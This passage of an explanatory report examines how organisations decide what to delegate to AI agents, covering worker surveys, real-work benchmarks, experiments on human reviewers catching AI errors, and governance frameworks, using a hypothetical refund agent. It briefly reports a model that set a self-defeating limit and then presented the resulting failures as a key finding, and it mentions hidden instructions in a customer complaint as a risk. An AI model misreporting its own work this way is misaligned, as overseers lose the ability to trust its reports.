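The scale may not measure what workers want. The survey asked how much collaboration "would be needed to complete this task effectively", so a clerk who enjoys judging damage claims but thinks the AI agent does it very well should answer "none". Workers may have chosen higher levels than experts did because they had a lower opinion of AI, or because they knew about difficulties that a one-line task description leaves out.

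The averages are also less reliable than the number of respondents suggests. After adjusting for workers' backgrounds and attitudes, Shao and colleagues found that differences between tasks accounted for only about 5% of the variance in workers' desire for automation. In Wang's survey, differences between AI challenges accounted for a similarly small share. In WORKBank, the 5% corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.26 points between tasks, compared with 1.12 points between ratings of the same task. The database has at most about eight ratings per task on average, so the typical random error in a task's average is about 0.4 points. This error is larger than the real differences between tasks, and many tasks near a border would probably change zones if other workers had rated them.

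To address this problem, the researchers repeated the analysis on 238 tasks with a stronger signal, meaning that workers agreed closely and the average ratings were far from the overall mean. The share rose to about 40%, but selecting tasks this way would raise it almost automatically. The proportion of tasks in each zone stayed about the same, which is reassuring about the totals but does not show that any particular task is in the right zone. The retailer would learn more by asking its own clerks than by looking up their tasks in WORKBank.

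### Surveys from 2026

Other researchers have reused these questions. *Auditing Student-AI Collaboration* (2026) adapted the Human Agency Scale to 12 academic tasks, such as debugging code, to compare how involved online computer-science students wanted to be with how they used AI. *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?* (2026) used the scale with both workers and developers, since developers' preferences may affect how much a finished system involves people.

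Ghia, Ranjit and colleagues (2026), in *Will AI Agents Free Us From Meaningless Work?*, come closest to a replication. They asked 202 US workers the same two questions about automation and collaboration, covering 171 O*NET tasks. They added five statements based on the anthropologist David Graeber's theory of "bullshit jobs", such as "The task feels pointless". When a task scored one standard deviation higher on these statements, workers' desire to automate it was 0.39 points higher on a five-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.48). They also thought such tasks needed less collaboration, by about 0.22 points.

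Ghia and colleagues conclude that such tasks are suitable for AI because workers both want to hand them over and see this as feasible. They measure feasibility with the collaboration question, which Shao and colleagues had used to measure desired human agency. Under either interpretation, the question does not test whether AI can do the tasks. Workers who are tired of a task may also persuade themselves that it would be easy to automate.

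Tasks that feel pointless can still matter. Processing loan applications and reviewing legal documents both scored high for pointlessness, but mistakes in either could be expensive. Ghia and colleagues acknowledge that such work may serve compliance or accountability. At the retailer, clerks might resent typing a reason for every refund, but managers may need those reasons to notice that a supplier's vases keep breaking. If a task feels pointless, clerks will probably welcome the agent, but someone may still need to check its work.

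Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) extended the method beyond paid work in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*. They surveyed 289 US adults with experience of AI on 45 uses of AI agents, from booking travel to emotional support. Each person rated one use in each of nine areas of life, so an average of about 58 people rated each use, far more than in the earlier surveys. People were more willing to delegate communication and travel than mental health, physical health and professional work.

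Trust again predicted willingness to delegate, as did having used AI for the task before and expecting to save money. People wanted less automation where they thought it would make their lives less fulfilling. Privacy concerns made no independent difference. People who wanted AI to take the lead also tended to want automation, but those two questions are nearly the same.

In their written answers, many respondents wanted the agent to do most of a task while they kept oversight or the final decision. Wheeler and colleagues therefore argue that delegation involves several choices, including who carries out the work and who has authority over it. A single rating of how much automation someone wants cannot record an answer like "do it all, but ask me before you pay".

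### One damage claim, several answers

Suppose the retailer rates one task, deciding whether to refund a customer who reports that an $80 vase arrived broken. These answers are hypothetical:

| Criterion | Answer | Suggested arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | AI could help clerks compare the message, photograph and order | Use AI in some way |
| Motivation | Clerks find the claims tedious | Hand over |
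| Difficulty | Upset customers need tact | Person leads |
| Risk | A wrong refusal could lose a customer | Person checks or decides |
| Trust | Clerks doubt that the agent can tell a crack from a reflection | Person leads |
| Wishes and capability | Clerks rate their wish for automation 4, and experts rate AI's capability 4 | "Green light" to automate |
| Human Agency Scale | Clerks and experts choose H3 | Share the work |
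| Trial on past claims | The agent gets 10% wrong | Review before action |

The clerks can want automation and distrust the agent without contradicting themselves, because when they are asked whether they want a task automated, they are told to assume that the AI can do it completely. Their answers could put the claim in the green-light zone even if no clerk would trust the current agent with it.

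The zones also leave out the consequences of an error. Shao and colleagues asked workers whether each task involved uncertainty or high-stakes decisions, but the answers do not affect the task's zone. The retailer accounts for consequences by putting the trial result into the cost rule, under which this $80 claim needs review but a $40 one would not.

Even the clerks' wishes depend on how the retailer describes the task. Payroll clerks in WORKBank gave an average rating of 4.60 to issuing and recording pay adjustments to correct earlier errors, one of the highest in the database. Ticket agents gave 1.50 to tracing lost baggage for customers, one of the lowest. Refunding a missing parcel involves a similar payment and a similar search. The retailer should ask its clerks about each separately rather than rely on an average from a few people in another industry.

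None of these ratings comes from customers. The client version of Lubars and Tan's survey is the closest equivalent, because respondents answered questions about tasks that someone else would do for them.

### Ratings compared with tests on real work

By early 2025, experts had placed about three quarters of WORKBank's tasks in the two zones where they rated AI as more capable. Direct tests with much newer models have produced results less favourable to AI.

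*JobBench* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) has 130 test tasks based on work that WORKBank respondents wanted to delegate. Agents received a folder of source files, some of which conflicted, and were graded on an average of about 36 yes-or-no criteria per task. The best of 36 combinations of model and agent software, Claude Opus 4.7 with Claude Code, scored 45.9% on the harder half of the tasks.

The scoring was strict, because an agent got no credit for a group of related criteria unless it met all of them. The test still shows a weakness of ratings, because an expert rating a one-line task description could have had a much easier job in mind than the one tested. For example, O*NET describes one of a reporter's tasks as checking reference materials to obtain relevant facts, which sounds well within AI's abilities. In *JobBench*, the agent given this task had to compare several years of water-quality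 data with federal guidance and identify the communities at risk.

Results also depend on how much of the job a test includes. *GDPval* (2025) compares AI output with that of human experts on tasks that take professionals seven hours on average. Li and colleagues report a comparison in which models scored above 70 on *GDPval* but under 40 on the team's own harder tasks. They attribute the gap partly to *GDPval*'s tidier source material. A retailer that tested its agent only on complete, well-written complaints would probably overestimate it for the same reason.

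The Remote Labor Index tests agents on real freelance projects. HCAMag's *Your AI agent isn’t as capable as you think, research finds* reports that the best agent completed 2.5% of them to a professional standard in late 2025, and that the figure was still below 5% by mid-2026. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports substantial progress with newer models, including Claude Fable 5.

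It also describes a bathroom design for which GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture, although the 3D model the picture was supposed to show was malformed. Someone who saw only the picture would have rated the AI as capable. The center concludes that human judges are still necessary. *JobBench* used a language model as its judge and checked it against another language model, which does not show that either model would agree with a professional.

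Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, tested models on tasks its own staff do and judged the results by the standards it applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reports that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. The paper counts this as failure because Epoch would have rejected or revised all of the work if a person had submitted it. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of runs could not return an answer, then reported those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

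A month later, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that all six models tested fell short of the employee standard, including GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, the top two models on Epoch's index of benchmark results. An expert who rated AI's capability from benchmarks alone could easily have overestimated how much of this work it can do.

These tasks come from one research organisation and are harder than most refunds, so the method is more useful to the retailer than the scores are. The retailer could give the agent several hundred past requests, including messy ones, and have experienced clerks grade each decision as if a new colleague had made it. This would produce the error rate that the cost rule requires, which can't be obtained from ratings of 1 to 5.

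### How quickly ratings age

Capability ratings go out of date within months. Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model, scored 21.9% on *JobBench*, less than half of what Opus 4.7 scored with the same agent software. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* describes how Epoch researcher Anson Ho tried to automate part of his job in February 2026. The AI failed all three tasks, and Ho expected that to change by the end of the decade. By October, Hong and colleagues had dropped a basic chart-making task from their tests because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt. Epoch now partly automates its chart-making.

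GPT-6.2 Astra, like GPT-6 Astra before it, did not meet Epoch's employee standard, so the retailer cannot assume that an update has fixed its agent's mistakes. It should record which model it tested and repeat the trial whenever the model changes. MITRE recommends a readiness review every six to twelve months, which would be too infrequent for this purpose.

Other criteria, such as accountability, depend less on capability. A more accurate agent makes fewer wrong refusals, but someone at the retailer still has to answer for the ones it makes. Surveys of workers' preferences reveal little about this. *From Tool to Agent* (2026) points out that they mainly ask what workers want AI to do, whereas workers who use deployed AI have to operate within its arrangements for authority and accountability. A clerk who would gladly hand over damage claims might reconsider on learning that they would still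 be blamed for the agent's mistakes.

Workers' wishes probably depend on how capable AI is, although they should in principle be fairly stable because the question already assumes that the AI succeeds. When Shao and colleagues asked workers how they imagined using AI, 28% expressed concerns or negative feelings. Of these, 45% distrusted its accuracy or reliability and 23% feared for their jobs. Better AI could reduce that distrust but increase the fear of job loss.

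The value of human contact is probably the most durable of these criteria, though it partly reflects doubts about AI's social skills. In Lubars and Tan's survey, people thought AI almost as able to read bedtime stories to their child as to schedule an important business meeting (3.2 and 3.6 out of 5). But their willingness to delegate averaged only 1.8 out of 4 for the stories, compared with 3.0 for the meeting. Only five people rated each task, but a better reading voice seems unlikely to have changed many parents' minds. The retailer could ask its customers whether they feel similarly about complaints. Many may not care who refunds a kettle, but may want to speak to a person when a wedding present arrives broken.

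## How well people check AI work: evidence from experiments

Keeping a person in the process protects an organisation only if that person catches the AI's mistakes. The cost rule for refunds assumed that clerks catch 30% of these mistakes. Experiments give some idea of how realistic that figure is.

### People and AI together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people, an AI and the two combined performed, and together they gave 370 comparisons. On average, the combination did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39), but 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone.

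When people chose between fixed options, the combination of human and AI performed 0.27 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. When they created something, such as a text or an image, it performed 0.19 standard deviations better, although only 34 comparisons covered such tasks and the gain could be due to chance. Approving a refund is a decision, while writing the reply to the customer is a creation task, so the online retailer might gain more from clerks who improve the agent's drafts than from clerks who approve its decisions.

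The result depended even more on whether people or the AI were better at the task to begin with. When people were more accurate, the combination beat both by 0.46, but when the AI was more accurate, adding people made the result 0.54 worse than the AI alone. One experiment used an AI with 73% accuracy on two different tasks. People identified 81% of birds correctly on their own and 90% with the AI's help. They spotted fake hotel reviews only 55% of the time on their own and 69% with the AI's help, which was still below the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust their own judgement over the AI's.

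These results don't show that organisations should remove people wherever an AI scores higher. An organisation often doesn't know in advance whether the person or the AI will do better, and the experiments measured performance, not whether anyone could be held accountable for the outcome. The experiments also varied greatly and predate today's agents. But in over 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, which is close to review before action.

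### How many mistakes reviewers catch

Researchers first described automation bias in aviation and later found it in medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, summarises a study in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Very experienced readers rated 82.3% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. The accuracy of inexperienced readers fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

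Four experiments from 2025 and 2026 used tasks closer to a refund clerk's work. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) asked online workers to check figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from companies' tables of greenhouse gas emissions. The researchers wrote the figures, copying the kinds of error that language models had made on such tables.

In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), people with at least basic Python skills completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, visibly failed the automatic checks in two, and had a silent defect in the other two, meaning it passed the checks but broke one of the requirements. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions.

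In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked employees of a large technology firm to judge answers that an agent had found on the web. Participants saw either the usual record of the agent's steps or a new display that also listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions.

The fourth experiment, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, was a randomised trial in Pakistan. Doctors who had taken a 20-hour course on AI diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three of the cases.

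| Experiment | Reviewers | Share of AI output that was wrong | Errors caught | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beck and colleagues | 2,784 | 4 of the 7 scored items | 82% of misspelt figures, about 77% of figures from the wrong year or category, 31% of errors that required knowing the rules | About 54 seconds per item |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | 36 | 4 of 6 tasks, 2 of them silently | 28 of 71 silent defects (39%) | 10.8 minutes if resolved, 5.8 if not |
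| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues | 12 | Half | 13 of 24 with either display (54%) | Just under 4 minutes per answer |
| Trial with doctors | 44 | 3 of 6 cases, for half of the doctors | Not counted, but diagnostic scores were 14 points lower with flawed advice | 75 minutes for all six cases |

The catch rates for the web agent are calculated from averages published by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, and the sample was very small. In the trial with doctors, the 14-point drop is an average over all six cases. If the planted errors lowered scores only in the three cases that contained them, scores on those cases fell by about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of the doctors consulted the advice, although they did not have to use it.

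In the refund example, review is never worth its cost if reviewers catch less than 13% of errors. Reviewers in these experiments caught more than that, but they still missed many, and the average does not show which ones. Beck's reviewers were good at noticing figures that did not match the table but poor at noticing those that matched it and broke the rules for what counts. Overall, they handled 66% to 68% of the items correctly, compared with the 57% they would have scored by calling every suggestion wrong without looking.

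Similarly, the retailer's clerk will probably notice that the agent refunded $89 for an $80 vase, but may not notice that it applied the furniture policy.

### Checks that could not have found the error

Dissanayake and colleagues traced what people did before they accepted code with a silent defect. Laziness does little to explain why they accepted it, since in 65 of the 71 cases the participant did more than the compulsory check.

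In 23 cases these extra checks were generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work. In 40 cases participants looked for a specific risk, and in 35 of those they produced evidence that could have revealed the defect. They recognised what the evidence meant in 30 cases and fixed the code in 26. They fixed two more defects in other ways.

In one task, the agent's code was supposed to add up a member's charges and subtract any refunds, but it ignored the refunds. Running the supplied example might not reveal the error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero.

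Participants usually could not tell when their checking had failed. In 34 of the 43 cases where the defect remained, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. An organisation will therefore learn very little by asking its reviewers whether they are checking properly.

The retailer also cannot assume that slower reviewers are better. People who fixed a silent defect spent nearly twice as long on the task, but some of that time was for the repair itself. Beck's reviewers spent an average of 55 seconds on an item whether they judged it correctly or not, although those who took longest over the whole task did somewhat better. The retailer should give clerks a specific check, such as comparing the order number with the one in the customer's message, and enough time to do it.

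### What changes the catch rate

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* cites an experiment in which people searched images for a target. They missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, trained radiologists and airport baggage screeners show the same effect, which has proved hard to reduce.

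Searching an image differs from checking a refund decision, but clerks may well catch a smaller share of the refund agent's errors than participants caught in the experiments on checking. The agent was wrong 2% of the time, whereas at least half of the AI's output was wrong in most of those experiments.

A recent failure can make people more alert, though perhaps not for long. Dissanayake's participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. That second group had only six people, so the drop is weak evidence at best. Beck's reviewers did no better or worse after three wrong suggestions in a row than after three correct ones, possibly because they were given no sign of the errors.

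Beck and colleagues tested the effect of extra work by requiring half of their reviewers to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected an AI suggestion. These reviewers accepted more wrong suggestions but rejected fewer correct ones, and their overall accuracy was, if anything, slightly higher (68% against 66%). A form that makes clerks justify rejections but not approvals will push them towards approving. Whether that is a problem depends on whether accepting a wrong suggestion does more harm than rejecting a correct one.

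None of the four experiments varied how many cases a reviewer had to check, so they provide little evidence about the effect of workload. Beck and colleagues cite earlier research in which people relied more on an AI's suggestions when time was short. In interviews that Dissanayake and colleagues held before their experiment, AI users said they did the same, and that they also checked less when little was at stake or once the AI had been right for a while.

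In the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, showing reviewers an explanation or the AI's confidence did not help them on average. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research in which explanations sometimes made people rely on AI too much, but reduced over-reliance when checking the answer was easy compared with solving the problem.

An explanation can make people more confident in wrong answers, as happened with a new display that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested. Participants who found an error found it faster with the new display, in about 230 seconds instead of 271. But participants missed as many errors as with the old display, and when they accepted a wrong answer they were more confident in it (4.8 out of 7 instead of 3.6). The display relied on the agent's own assessment of whether it had met each requirement, so it put a green tick beside requirements that the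 agent had wrongly assessed as met. Participants who accepted wrong answers often said that the agent's process looked reasonable.

Showing people the case against the AI's answer may work better. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), people moved towards a language model's guess after talking to it. Those who also saw arguments for both possible answers were no more accurate overall, but they did better on questions where the model was wrong. *Trusting the Tool* summarises research on another remedy, having people decide before they see the AI's recommendation. A clerk could look at the photograph of the vase and record a verdict first, but this would take up much of the time the agent was supposed to save.

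Beck and colleagues offered half of their reviewers a £0.75 bonus for finishing in the most accurate 10%, but it made no meaningful difference. The bonus was small and few reviewers could expect to win it, so a better incentive might still work.

Knowledge of the work seems to matter more than experience with AI. In the programming experiment, beginners resolved 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. The doctors' 20 hours of AI training did not protect them from the AI's errors either. In Beck's experiment, people with a favourable view of AI let more errors through, while sceptics caught more but also changed more correct answers. For damage claims, the retailer should probably choose clerks who have handled a lot of returns over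 clerks who are enthusiastic about AI.

Expertise may also explain some disagreement among earlier studies. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Those four all used experts on tasks from their own field, and where other studies of such experts did find the bias, the evidence was much weaker. The survey suggests that other participants had no incentive to check properly, but they also knew less about the subject, which fits the newer results better.

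### Who decides which cases a person sees

The retailer's clerks will not see every refund, and often the AI chooses which ones they see. In "learning to defer", a model handles the cases it is confident about and passes the rest to a person.

A model that passes some cases to people can pass on a disproportionate share of the rare ones. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) tested three methods for doing this on chest X-rays, where the rarer diagnosis made up about 3% of the training images. When the methods passed on about a tenth of all cases, they passed on between 38% and 48% of the rare ones.

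The researchers then asked 226 people to classify 150 galaxy images each, as if a model had passed them on. People whose images came overwhelmingly from one class were less accurate on that class than people who saw a balanced mixture. This differs from the rarity effect found in visual search, where people miss the uncommon item. Pesenti and colleagues suspect that participants expected a more even mixture and began to doubt correct answers when the same class kept coming up.

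A clerk who receives almost only genuine damage claims might similarly start refusing some of them. Telling clerks what share of claims to expect to be genuine could help, but the experiment did not test that.

How well a model recognises the cases it is likely to get wrong also determines how much review an organisation needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its cases and the other 29.6%. On 10,000 refunds a month, a gap like that would mean 960 extra reviews, which a retailer would not anticipate if it compared agents by accuracy alone.

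People are also unreliable at choosing when to rely on AI. The doctors could decide when to consult ChatGPT and when to ignore it, but those who received flawed advice still did worse. In the experiment with birds and hotel reviews, people seemed to know when to rely on the AI only where they were good at the task themselves. People who want to delegate a task because they are bad at it may therefore also be bad at judging when to rely on the AI.

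Deciding in advance which parts of a task go to people and which go to AI avoids some of these judgements, but only three of the 106 experiments in the meta-analysis tested this. Their average effect was positive (0.22), but the margin of error was so wide that the true effect could easily be negative. For now, the retailer could escalate cases based on conditions that do not depend on the agent's confidence, such as the value of the item, along with a random sample of the cases the agent classifies as easy.

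### When nobody owns the result

If one agent can't reliably check its own work, a second might be able to. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Aligning AI Teams* with teams of Anthropic's Claude models. In one task, the agents had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions required the program to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient, but no program could do both.

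The experiment compared a single agent doing the whole job with a manager agent dividing it among eight coders. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the team's program caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than the single agent's program, by 59 percentage points. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and between 1 and 5 points for the remaining two.

Responsibility had become diffuse. Agents in teams kept to their own part of the job and were less likely to run the finished program on real data, to notice the patients it missed, or to fix the problem if they did notice. These behaviours accounted for 84% of the gap in a statistical analysis, though that does not prove they caused it. They explained much less in a second task, building a news recommender.

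Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for safety did not close the gap on the sepsis task. Requiring coders to escalate concerns to the manager did not close it either, because an agent that considers only its own step has no concerns to escalate.

Naming one coder as safety lead, with authority to change any part of the program, raised the share of sepsis cases caught by 26 percentage points compared with an ordinary team. Having the manager write a safety specification before dividing the work raised it by 15 points. Doing both raised it by 32 points and was the most dependable, while the effect of either measure alone varied across models and tasks.

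The goals conflicted because catching more patients meant spending more, and the researchers assumed that the single agent's choice was the right balance. The teams included no people and no models from other companies. Still, the result suggests that if the retailer uses one agent to read complaints, another to apply the policy and a third to pay, it should name one person who tests the whole path from message to payment and can stop any of the three. Before it divides the work, it should also write down what must never happen.

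AI reviewers can still take on part of the checking. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) compared AI and human comments on instruction files for coding agents. Formatting took up 19.0% of the AI comments and 2.8% of the human ones, while missing content took up 5.4% of the AI comments and 24.6% of the human ones. The best of three AI reviewers found 3.9% of the 1,912 concerns that people had raised. The test counted only those concerns, so AI reviewers got no credit for noticing other problems. But the results support letting software check that a refund record is complete while a person judges whether the policy should apply.

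### Whether a human check gives false assurance

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examined 41 policy documents and concluded that they rest on an untested assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively. People defer to algorithms that are wrong and overrule ones that are right. Police in London judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct about three times as often as they actually were. Judges in several parts of the United States regularly overrode recommendations to release defendants.

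Green argues that a requirement for human oversight can therefore do harm, by making a faulty system look safe enough to adopt and by moving the blame from the leaders who chose the system to the front-line worker who approved its output. If an organisation expects its staff to override a system often, Green says it should improve the system or stop using it. At the retailer, a clerk with three minutes per claim would take the blame for a wrong refusal, even though the managers had made it likely by choosing that agent.

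*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that reviewing only the finished output cannot reliably catch agents' errors and that people need to supervise agents while they work. But supervision during the work is not enough on its own. In an earlier study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, 12 people could watch an agent work, edit its plan and take over its browser. Ten of the 12 completed attempts to work out the savings from annual aquarium passes still ended in a wrong answer.

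Organisations can design a review process and test whether it works. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested one in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 doctors six cases with advice from ChatGPT, half of it deliberately wrong. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light based on three other language models' ratings of the advice. These doctors' diagnostic scores were 7.6 points higher than the others' (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

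The traffic light may have helped simply because it gave reviewers a good second opinion. The other models could probably spot an error that researchers had planted more easily than one that language models tend to share. Still, the trial shows that the same kind of reviewer can do measurably better when the review is arranged differently.

Green's claim that people cannot provide reliable oversight is too general. In the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, people who were better than the AI at a task improved on its results, and Green also cites child-welfare staff who overrode many of an algorithm's errors. But Green's practical proposal is still sound. It would keep human oversight but require agencies, before they adopt an algorithm, to show evidence that their form of oversight works and submit that evidence to public review. The trial by Qazi and colleagues provides roughly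 this kind of evidence, so it supports Green's proposal as much as it answers the criticism of human oversight. A company that has never measured how many errors its reviewers catch, or how many correct decisions they overturn, has no grounds for counting them as a safeguard.

### Months of routine checking

Participants in an experiment work for an hour or two and know they are being watched, whereas a clerk checks refunds for months, with interruptions and a queue waiting. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) argues that most empirical research on overseeing AI uses artificial checking tasks and indirect measures, leaving a gap between research and practice.

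Performance could improve or decline over those months. Dissanayake's participants saw their results after three tasks, and the share of silent defects they resolved rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. More of their checks were relevant to the task, though they didn't check more often. Clerks who learn which of their approvals were wrong might improve in the same way. Many never find out, because a customer who was wrongly refused may just shop elsewhere. Boredom, trust and the rarity of errors would tend to make performance worse, and an hour in a laboratory is too short to show which effect is stronger.

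Evidence from real work is harder to interpret. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial with real patients, found that doctors' notes were practically indistinguishable whether or not a chatbot had prepared the consultation. This suggests that the doctors were not copying the chatbot's assessments, but it doesn't show that they would have noticed a wrong one.

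The retailer could run the missing experiment itself by adding a few invented claims with known errors to the clerks' ordinary queue every week, with payments disabled for those claims, and comparing the catch rate in the first month with the rate in the sixth. The clerks should know that there are test cases, but not which ones they are. Planted cases also make errors less rare, which may keep the clerks more alert to the real ones, so the measured rate could be higher than the team would achieve without them.

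## How frameworks and laws set limits for AI agents

Even if an organisation knows how often its AI agent makes mistakes and how often its reviewers notice them, it still has to write down what the agent may do. Several recent frameworks offer methods for deciding this, and European law rules out some options.

### Readiness for one system

Most readiness frameworks rate a whole organisation. *Beyond Model Readiness*, by Erika Fille Legara and two colleagues at the Philippine education department's AI research centre, instead proposes a way to judge whether an institution is ready to deploy one system at one scale. The framework, Institutional Alignment Readiness (IAR), has five dimensions:

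- Institutional and operational compatibility: someone has the authority to approve, pilot or reject the system, and it fits front-line work.
- Data ecosystem maturity: the institution can collect and share representative data at the scale the system needs.
- Human oversight capacity: qualified reviewers can overrule the system and refer people for help.
- Fiscal sustainability: there is money for maintenance and retraining after the pilot.
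- Regulatory alignment readiness: the institution has settled the legal basis, consent and privacy, and people can contest the results.

The assessment ends in one of four decisions: the institution is not ready, or it is ready for internal validation, a limited pilot or broader deployment. Some deficits block deployment, some restrict it to a pilot, and others only need monitoring.

If nobody at the online retailer can reverse a payment at weekends, the retailer could still run its refund agent from Monday to Friday. If its contract with the payment company forbids automated payments, it cannot run the agent at all. If the warehouse logs parcels an hour late, the retailer could run the agent and keep track of the delay.

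The authors set no cut-offs or weights because they think two cases cannot justify any, so two committees could reach different decisions about the same system. They are also inconsistent about whether strength in one dimension can make up for weakness in another. They say the cases do not settle this, but they also call each dimension "independently necessary", which would rule it out.

Both cases come from a large public school system. In the first, software estimates young children's body measurements from ordinary photographs, to find those who may need a referral. One school visit produced enough data for an early model within two months. Extending data collection to more schools took over six months longer, because the team had to negotiate access at each site and fit around the school calendar. About a dozen schools had used the system when the paper appeared.

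In the second case, software analyses recordings of pupils reading aloud for signs of early learning risk. The software, now in a limited pilot, replaced an earlier project that the team abandoned because the data did not exist. Before any expansion, internal reviewers required limits on who could see a child's risk score, protection against stigmatising labels, formal referral routes and a plan for changes of leadership.

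The paper concludes that both systems stalled for institutional rather than technical reasons. The second case supports this better than the first. In the first, the team held the model back partly because its training data covered too narrow a range of schools, which an ordinary technical evaluation should also catch. The paper also derives its five dimensions from these two cases, so the same cases cannot be used to test them. It calls for independent teams to try the framework in other sectors and countries.

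They recommend that technical staff, compliance experts, front-line operators and an outside reviewer carry out the assessment together and repeat it at each stage. At the retailer, clerks would then help judge whether they have time to review damage claims.

### From objectives to permission

IAR helps an institution decide whether to deploy a system, but not which actions to allow it. *AI-GRACE* (Cuneo, Chun and Khanna, 2026) proposes a method for the second decision. The name stands for Agentic Intelligence-Governance, Risk, Assurance, Controls, and Evidence.

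Under governance, the organisation writes a charter that states the result it wants, how it will measure success, who is affected and which actions are off limits. The charter also names a credible alternative, such as conventional software or a service run by people. A separate register lists the organisation's obligations and records whether each comes from law, a contract, company policy or strategy, so that a cost target doesn't override a legal duty.

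The team then looks for risks in seven domains. The examples here apply them to the refund agent:

| Risk domain | Example at the retailer |
|---|---|
| Mission and value | Correcting wrong refunds costs more than the agent saves |
| AI behaviour and authority | The agent picks the wrong one of two lamp orders |
| Safety and human impact | A customer with a wrongly refused claim cannot reach a person |
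| Cybersecurity | A customer hides instructions to the agent in a complaint |
| Privacy | The agent's reply reveals another customer's address |
| Operational resilience | The payment system times out and the agent pays twice |
| Legal, regulatory and policy | The retailer fails to tell customers that they are dealing with AI |

One failure can fall under several domains. Hidden instructions in a complaint might lead the agent to reveal an address and pay out money. The team records this as one chain of events to avoid counting the incident more than once.

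For each serious risk, the team specifies a test to run before release (assurance), a technical limit while the agent runs (controls) and a record to keep (evidence). To guard against paying a refund twice, the retailer could cut the connection just after a test refund goes through and see what the agent does next. The payment system could refuse a second refund for the same item. The record would come from the payment system, because the agent's own note that it has paid doesn't prove that it did.

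Cuneo and colleagues want software outside the agent to enforce important prohibitions wherever feasible. For example, a payment system that blocks duplicate payments stops an agent from paying twice even if the agent misreads an instruction not to.

The team then compares these requirements with what the organisation already has, and gives each candidate tool or service one of four fit states: sufficient, partially sufficient, absent or not yet demonstrated. The retailer's payment system might be sufficient for refunds that clerks enter, but not yet demonstrated for those that an agent enters. This assessment is stricter than many maturity models, in which owning a tool or having a policy can earn credit.

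Deployment then depends on three separate conditions. The organisation must have shown that its technology can support the agent, the law and its own contracts and policies must permit the use, and an accountable person must accept the remaining risk. The result is an Agent Operating Envelope, a record of what the agent may and may not do, within what limits, and when it must escalate or stop. A Risk-Aligned Independence Level (RAIL) summarises it:

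| Level | Name | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Assist | Find, summarise and present information |
| 1 | Recommend | Recommend an action that a person then decides on and carries out |
| 2 | Act with approval | Carry out a consequential action once a person approves it |
| 3 | Bounded autonomous | Carry out a defined class of actions without individual approval, and escalate at set boundaries |
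| 4 | High-authority autonomous | Coordinate broader tasks under supervision |

Level 2 is review before action. Monitoring would usually fall under level 3. The level applies to each kind of action, so one agent can have several levels. The envelope takes precedence over the level.

Cuneo and colleagues say that a risk score should not set the level mechanically, so two teams using the method with identical risk registers could authorise different levels. An organisation that has measured error rates and losses could use a cost rule to narrow the disagreement.

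### A fictional bank

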